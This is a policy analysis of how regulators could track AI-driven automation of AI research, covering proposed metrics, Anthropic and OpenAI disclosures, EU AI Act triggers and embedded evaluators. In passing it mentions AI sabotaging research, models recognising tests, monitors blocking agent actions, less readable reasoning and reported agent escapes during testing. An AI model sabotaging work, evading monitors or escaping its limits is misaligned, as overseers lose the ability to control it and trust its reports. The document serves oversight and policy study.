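AI companies now use their own models to help build new ones, from writing experiment code to monitoring training runs. Researchers call this *AI R&D automation*. If AI does more of the research, new methods may arrive faster than compute grows. A regulator that tracks how much of the research AI does could then spot a shift earlier than it would from test scores, which change only after a developer has built a new method into a model.

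### From more automation to faster progress

The argument rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company with enough chips could run many automated researchers in parallel, around the clock. The effect on compute thresholds could be large. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, the central estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* study, and AI then doubles that pace. Two years of gains would arrive in one, a 36-fold reduction, so a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take about 2.8 × 10^23 a year later.

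This assumes that research labour is the main limit on progress, but chips may be a tighter one. Both experiments and automated researchers need chips, so a company could have thousands of promising ideas and no spare capacity to test them. If progress were proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute, quadrupling labour on the same chips would only double progress. Chan and colleagues accept that compute could dampen the acceleration, but they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

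Tasks that only people can do are the other possible limit. Engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does half the work 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, because the other half still takes people as long as before. At 95% the speed-up is about 17, and at 100% it is 100, so the last five percentage points multiply the pace by about six. A shortage of chips would probably limit the speed-up well before it reached 100, but the percentage is still hard to use as a warning sign because a small increase near the end can have such a large effect. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the final bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while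 barely changing the metrics.

### The fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Some track how much research is done by AI, while others track how well people can still supervise it.

| Metric | What it measures | Who would collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Companies, outside testers | Real research is messier; answers may leak into training data |
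| 2. Comparison trials | AI alone, people alone, and both together | Companies, research groups | People's skills vary, so results are hard to compare over time |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | Shows nothing about whether an AI would try it unprompted |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendencies such as sabotage or cheating | Companies, outside testers | Models may recognise the test |
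| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Companies, outside researchers | Does not separate AI's contribution from other causes |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up | Companies, with outside survey designers | People misjudge their own productivity |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Companies, reporting privately to governments | Staff may play down AI's role |
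| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Companies, with outside software | Hours are not output, and priorities change |
| 9. Defects | Share of AI-produced work with errors | Companies | Companies may define errors and reviews differently |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Companies, reporting privately to governments | AI may evade detection |
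| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Can rise while automation rises |
| 12. Use of compute | Split between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Companies, or outsiders using spending data | Shifts with customer demand |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Companies, reporting privately to governments | Rises with chip prices or larger training runs |
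| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the rules |

Capital share is one of the easiest measures to calculate, and it shows why a single measure isn't enough. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending to pay for a larger training run, the share rises to 89%, even though AI does no more of the research. A breakdown of the company's compute use would reveal this, since the extra spending would appear under training instead of internal AI use. Headcount can mislead in the opposite direction, because a company may hire more researchers as automation advances. As long as people still do the tasks that limit overall progress, AI makes each researcher more valuable.

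Most of these metrics measure automation that has already happened. Tests of AI on research tasks can give earlier warning, but a good score on a well-defined task is a poor guide to what AI contributes to a real project. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company seeking investment would have an incentive to overstate it.

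### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic published some of this evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks and rates AI's part in each from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

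Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the evidence came from internal work records, including Slack messages. Epoch AI published its scale only in June, so Anthropic presumably rated February's work in retrospect, from whatever the records contained. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Ratings that are too high would inflate the level of the index, but they would distort the trend only if the size of the error or the kind of records changed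 over time.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the underlying change look steeper than it was. If a quarter of the work moved from level 3 to level 4 and nothing else changed, the headline figure would rise by 25 percentage points, but the average rating by only a quarter of a level. Tests that give credit only for exactly right answers produce sudden jumps in the same way.

Anthropic also released figures on supervision. About 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any time in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked at least 21,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These low rates are reassuring only if the monitors catch most of the behavior they are meant to catch.

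### Leading a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

Later in September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The twofold figure comes from the company's safety policy, which, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, sets a threshold at compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

Amdahl's law shows how this can be true while Claude leads 26% of the work. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else sped up, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The collaborative work matters too, so suppose that AI makes the 26% four times as fast, another 64% 1.3 times as fast and the remaining 10% no faster:

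1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 4 + 0.64 ÷ 1.3 + 0.10) ≈ 1.5

To reach a speed-up of 2, the collaborative work would have to go about 1.9 times as fast. These speeds are invented, and the calculation treats the percentages as shares of the time people would have needed. If Claude mainly leads quick tasks, or experiments nobody would otherwise have run, the effect on the overall pace would be even smaller.

Human review became this kind of limit at Anthropic because Claude produced so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Research also takes time to benefit a released model, so work that Claude led in August could hardly have affected the scores of models finished by then.

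The claim about acceleration may not hold for much longer. METR's November estimates are a 1.9-fold acceleration, with about 80% of it due to AI, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7-fold. That is below twofold, but the upper end of METR's range would put AI's contribution at about 2.4-fold. METR's baseline differs from the one in the policy, so its figure can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

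### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced person several days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

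Much of the supporting data measures how heavily staff use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile exceeded $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than the staff worked. These figures measure inputs, much as FLOP totals do, so an agent that took twice as long over the same task would raise them.

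Two other findings are closer to research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Another AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and it did so only for tasks with a clear outcome. By definition, the intern works "under human direction" and handles some tasks that take days. The intervention rate on tasks of a few hours suggests that it still needs a good deal of that direction.

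OpenAI classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of tasks and found that high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. But deciding which experiment to run next may take a single sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines, so AI could influence many such decisions before planning's share of the output rose noticeably. A survey of high-stakes decisions, the seventh metric in the table, would measure that influence better.

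### Why more data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop for researchers, forecasters and policy experts who disagreed about where automation was heading. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how research works.

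In the *explosion* model, AI takes over a growing share of research, each improvement speeds up the next, and researchers soon overcome apparent obstacles. In the *fizzle* model, AI takes over just as much, but the extra research yields too little to sustain this feedback loop. Under *Amdahl's law*, AI speeds up some activities, but the others limit overall progress. The *expanding pie* model assumes that people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain central even if progress becomes very fast.

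Anthropic's 26% is consistent with all four models. Someone who expects an explosion can read it as an early point on a steep curve, while a sceptic can reply that Claude has taken over the tasks that were easiest to specify and check, and that its progress will slow when it reaches the others. Evidence of weakness is just as open to interpretation. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, some people saw a sign of limited intelligence and others saw poor software that somebody would soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

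They still want more data, and suggest tracking AI's progress through a sequence of research skills, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas and finally setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Evidence that AI has those skills might appear only shortly before full automation, but the time it takes to move between the earlier skills could offer a rough forecast. Tracking what staff do may also help. If researchers who hand over their old tasks keep finding new ones that AI can't do, that supports the expanding pie view. If they run out of things to do while progress speeds up, that view is much harder to defend.

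### Who should publish the figures

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded in August with 23 recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They want companies to disclose five kinds of information:

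- the science behind general AI progress
- how well AI can automate particular research tasks
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents they have had
- the documents that describe how a model should behave

A shorter version, Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, says the law should require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and those behaviour documents. For the first three kinds, it recommends that staff and industry bodies press companies to publish voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described GPT-3's design and training in detail.

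They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but they are cautious because they are less sure how much it would accelerate capabilities, or whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks. A new regulatory system could concentrate power in a few companies, and badly designed rules could put more careful developers at a disadvantage. Some breakthroughs may also be too important to American strategic interests to make public. But they see a danger in doing nothing, because disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash and crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

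OpenAI goes further than they do on disclosure, and argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. The CSET report, which Khan helped to write, warns that strict requirements could give company lawyers more control over what staff now share informally with officials, and could fix outdated indicators in law. But under voluntary reporting, a company can change its definitions, or stop publishing when the numbers become uncomfortable. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI also aren't comparable at present, since one reports a share of work and the other mostly reports usage. A common format looks feasible, because Anthropic already uses Epoch AI's rating scale and OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of tasks.

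No outside organisation appears to publish a regular series on AI research automation yet. METR's November assessment is the closest thing to an independent check, but it covers one company at one time. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as its index, which could eventually produce a series. Outsiders can start sooner on headcount and compute use, which Chan and colleagues think can be estimated from public sources.

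## What the law makes developers report

Outsiders can estimate a company's headcount and compute, but they learn about its designs and training methods only if an insider tells them. The EU's AI Act gives regulators a legal right to ask for this information. It covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of tasks, and places extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, the potential to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

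### When the strictest rules apply

Under the main test in the European Commission's *Article 51*, as worded on 27 July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but compute is only evidence. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the Act, includes an explanatory passage that defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that definition, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP belongs in the strictest class if it matches the most advanced models.

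The same passage limits the compute total to work that improves the model before deployment, which leaves out the compute that customers use afterwards.

A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or becoming aware that it has, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The developer can contest the presumption that its model presents systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it does not (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

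The Commission can also designate a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
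- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Most of these criteria measure scale or popularity. None covers architecture, inference compute, or the readability of a model's reasoning. A new architecture would therefore matter only through its effects, mainly its benchmark results. Those effects could still be enough for designation, because the European Commission advises that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates the models behind AI agents. Regulators using this criterion could respond to gains from better software around a model, which do not add to training compute.

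### How outside scientists can raise an alarm

The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert*, a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

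*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel issues alerts to the AI Office. The panel has at most 60 members, who serve two-year terms and may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Any member can start preparing an alert, but a majority of the panel must vote to issue it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and this period is paused if it asks for more information.

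*EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that the panel has its full 60 members and has held its first meeting. An alert would therefore need 31 votes.

It is less clear how the panel would learn of a shift that a company had not made public. A *rapporteur*, a member assigned to lead a particular task, can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, but only if a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) supports the request. The rapporteur must also show that the task would be impossible without the documents, and the AI Office may refuse a request it considers disproportionate.

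If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and up to two other contributors may read them. An alert based on a secret architecture would then depend on the votes of at least 28 members who had not seen the evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes the panel better suited to assessing models whose abilities are already visible in public tests. An easier option is a hearing with outside experts, which three members can ask the chair to arrange. But the Commission must publish the participants and conclusions, so a hearing is poorly suited to discussing confidential designs.

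### What goes into a model report

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to covering the questions raised by a qualitative shift. The code is a voluntary way for developers of models with systemic risk to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Developers outside the code must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

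Signatories must send the AI Office a *model report* for each model they release in the EU. The report gives a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method and data, and of how these differ from those of the company's other models. It also describes how the developer uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which would give the AI Office some information about AI R&D automation. For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials don't have to rely on the scores alone.

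Another part of the report covers developments that change the risks or the methods for managing them. The code gives four examples:

- scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capability
- new architectures that materially improve capability or computational efficiency
- a chain of thought that people find harder to read
- training techniques that make it more efficient or practical to spread a training run across several sites

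The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so its developers could have reported it under either of the first two examples. The third example fits the dispute over GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report on monitorability, and that the code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office.

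Developers must also describe, again at a high level, the techniques they plan to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ in capabilities and behaviour. Only this part of the report could alert officials to a new method before they see a model that uses it.

### When the report arrives

The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days, but the developer must send an interim report straight away. The interim report must cover new architectures and less readable reasoning, but it can leave out the general description of the model.

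A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened its case for accepting the risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists further post-training, new tools and more inference compute among the possible reasons. All of these can raise capability with little or no increase in training compute. If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must update the report before releasing the changed model.

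A developer must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

The code leaves developers much discretion over what to include. A "high-level description" could be a page of useful detail or a sentence saying that the model is a transformer. A company also cannot see its rivals' unpublished designs, so it may not know whether its own design materially improves on the state of the art.

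### The first requests for information

The AI Office began using its powers within weeks of gaining them. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions were about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of a model.

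Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic soon led the European Commission to ask more questions. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and their reports must include the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, a problem that a reporting duty cannot solve.

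*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had signed the code, so its report on Astra should have covered any loss of readability. Outsiders can't tell whether the report omitted the matter, described it too vaguely, or prompted the Commission's question.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

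The two incidents happened during testing, and the Act contains exemptions for research. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that they could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemptions are broad, a company could use an unreleased model with a new design for months without having to report on it to the AI Office.

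Officials also need a way to check what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

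### The EU's triggers side by side

| Route | Trigger | What officials receive, and when | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language | Technical documentation; a public summary of training content | AI Office |
| Presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | A notice within two weeks | Commission; the developer may contest |
| Designation | Equivalent capabilities or impact | Whatever evidence the Commission gathers | Commission; the developer may seek reassessment |
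| Qualified alert | A majority vote of the scientific panel | A reasoned warning, which the AI Office handles within two weeks | AI Office |
| Model report | Release in the EU, a material change, or six months | Design, training, tests, risks and plans | AI Office |
| Incident report | A serious incident | Causes, harm and response, without undue delay | AI Office and national authorities |
| Information request | The Commission's decision to ask | Documents, by a deadline in the request | Commission, which may then evaluate the model |

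The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a thousand times higher. A developer may still be able to reuse much of its paperwork in both places. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a company's safety policy, draws mainly on the EU code and partly on California's law, SB 53.

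### A large developer adopts a new architecture

Suppose a large company that has signed the code releases a model on 1 March and files its report. In April it starts training a successor with looped layers, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as it used for the first model. It finishes training in June, uses the successor internally over the summer and releases it on 20 September.

The compute notice reaches the AI Office in spring or early summer and confirms that the company has trained another large model, which officials would have expected anyway. The company might have mentioned looping in its March report, among its plans for the next six months, but only if the researchers had already settled on it. The company could also argue that the successor is a separate model, and that it had to list only techniques for developing the existing one.

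An update to the March report would be due by 1 September, but the company can skip it because a more capable model is less than a month away. The AI Office may therefore first read about the new architecture on 20 September, about five months after training began. If the office allows a delay, the full description could arrive three weeks after that.

Officials would then have a good chance of noticing the change, because the company has to explain how the design differs from its earlier ones and whether the model's reasoning has become less readable. But by then the company has built the model and customers are starting to use it, so the law is more useful here for understanding a qualitative shift than for anticipating one.

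### A small developer reaches the frontier

Suppose a small company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's, and the model performs as well as the best in the world. Under the AI Act it is a general-purpose model, and its capabilities should put it in the strictest class. But its training compute is too low to trigger a notification, and the company may not have run the tests that would show how capable the model is.

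If the company releases the model, outsiders can test it. Suppose good benchmark results appear within a week, a panel member spends two weeks preparing an alert, and the panel takes another week to vote. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. The Commission might be ready to start asking questions six weeks after release, but it would still have to weigh the Annex XIII criteria before designating the model. If the company had published the model's parameters, anyone could have downloaded them by then.

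If the company does not release the model, the process may never start, because there are no public scores for the panel to examine, no customers to count and no release to trigger a model report.

Better methods could eventually take such a developer below the lower threshold too. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need less than 10^23 in about two years and seven months. If it improves threefold a year, that would take about four years and two months. An exception in the Commission's guidelines would help a little. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. This should cover a company that distils its own model, but it is less clear that it covers one that trains on a rival's output.

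### Counting inference

Adding inference compute to the threshold would address one of the largest omissions, but a simple total would measure the wrong thing. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like the one behind DeepSeek's R1, therefore uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If customers request a billion answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, the model uses

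10^9 × 1,000 × 7.4 × 10^10 = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day

It would pass 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half months without becoming any more capable. But running the same model for 100 million tokens on one very hard problem would take 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold.

Regulators would learn more from knowing how much compute a model uses per task and how its scores change as that amount rises. The code already treats a material increase in inference compute as a possible reason to update the model report. This would require more testing, because developers would have to measure performance at several levels of compute. They also can't control how much compute customers use once the parameters are public.

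### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold would cover the small developer, at least for a while. But to keep pace with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the EU would have to cut the threshold to about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP within three years. That is below the level at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose, and the strictest rules would then apply to students and very small firms.

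Erben and colleagues instead recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. Both proposals make sense, since lowering the threshold over time tracks a fixed level of danger and raising it tracks the frontier. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms as one reason to do so. The text of 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

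A regulator could avoid part of this conflict by setting a low threshold for a short notice, perhaps one page with a few standard test scores, and requiring full reports only for models that score well. Officials would still have many more notices to read, and a company could deliberately do badly on the tests.

### Using capability as the trigger

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is already a capability trigger, but it lacks a number that a developer can check. One possible rule, from Redwood Research's proposal on architecture, covers every model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. The frontier is gaining about 15 ECI points a year, so the cut-off would be roughly 7.5 points below the best current score.

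This rule would follow the frontier automatically and would cover the small developer, but it would be hard to apply near the boundary. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about 7 points wide, nearly as large as the whole margin. A model with one exceptional skill, such as hacking, could also have an average score well below the threshold. Somebody has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the rule applies, so every plausible developer would bear some of the cost of testing.

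Capability triggers do little to reveal the new architecture in the first test case, because that company is already subject to the strictest rules and looping doesn't necessarily raise its models' scores.

### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to companies instead of models. For example, a regulator might cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. Those companies would have duties throughout the year, regardless of what they were training or how they counted the computing operations used to train it.

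In the first test case, this could bring the report forward by months. The company could have to disclose a major architecture change when it commits to a large training run, or when staff start using the model, instead of at release. It would have no reason to argue over whether the successor was a new model. Officials could also ask about research automation across the whole company, which a report on one model can only partly describe.

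Earlier reports would contain more sensitive information, because they would describe designs that competitors had not yet seen in any product. They would also raise more false alarms, since many promising ideas fail at full scale. A spending threshold would need its own definitions, because a large technology company may spend heavily on AI without working near the frontier, and a developer could divide its research among affiliates to stay below the threshold.

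Small developers are the greater weakness of company-based rules. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run covers only the final training, but it suggests how little a company using published methods might spend. A spending threshold low enough to catch such a company would also cover many ordinary businesses. Company-based rules would therefore need to be combined with something like the Commission's power of designation, and officials would still have to find a small developer before they could designate it.

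## Staff, inspectors and intelligence services as sources

Officials looking for an unusual developer, or an unusual method at a familiar one, may do best to ask the people involved. A researcher can tell them which experiment surprised the team and which project has just received more chips. A compute total shows neither, and a report filed at release may arrive months later. Outsiders first heard of Astra's looped layers from an anonymous insider.

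Outsiders can learn of a company's new method from evaluators who work there, interviews with staff, or employees who come forward on their own. Some developers, especially those abroad, report to nobody, so governments depend on outside observation and espionage to monitor them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Both companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that also commits them to outside assessment.

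Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work on those terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove material in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed material.

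Of the things METR cannot see at Anthropic, architecture matters most for detecting a qualitative shift. Reuters also lists customer data and legally privileged information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it, but the evaluators would have to know enough to ask for them. If Anthropic adopted looped layers, METR's team would probably notice better scores or shorter written reasoning before it learned about the design.

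On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. The terms differ between assessors.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No architecture by default; narrow redactions |
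| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and how well monitors work | Access agreed for that run; monitor study still preliminary |
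| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, for monitoring and debugging | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the OpenAI projects is designed to find new methods or measure the pace of progress. An assessor might still come across a new method, but new methods are likely to appear first in internal-only models, and Transluce could not publish what it learned from those. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a warning could reach the company's overseers without reaching a government.

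In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint to NPR, pointing out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, HeadTopics' copy of the NPR story). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements.

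More access helps only if evaluators have time to use it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get too little access and too little time, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

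The host also chooses its evaluators and sometimes pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. METR takes no payment but accepts free use of the models.

Some protections for trade secrets would make a new method harder to recognise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would reduce leaks, but an evaluator who has seen two companies' methods can much more easily tell whether one of them is new.

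### What eleven weeks at Anthropic revealed

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, which began before the new arrangement and was separate from it, is the best evidence so far that inside access can reveal a change outsiders have missed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews.

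METR was also able to compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

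Zvi writes that before these findings, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Readers learned roughly how large the acceleration was, but Anthropic's redactions would have hidden any new training method that contributed to it. Regulators could address this by requiring evaluators to give the unredacted version to a small government office with strict security. Even that version might not show whether a new method contributed, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what it meant.

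### Interviews with researchers

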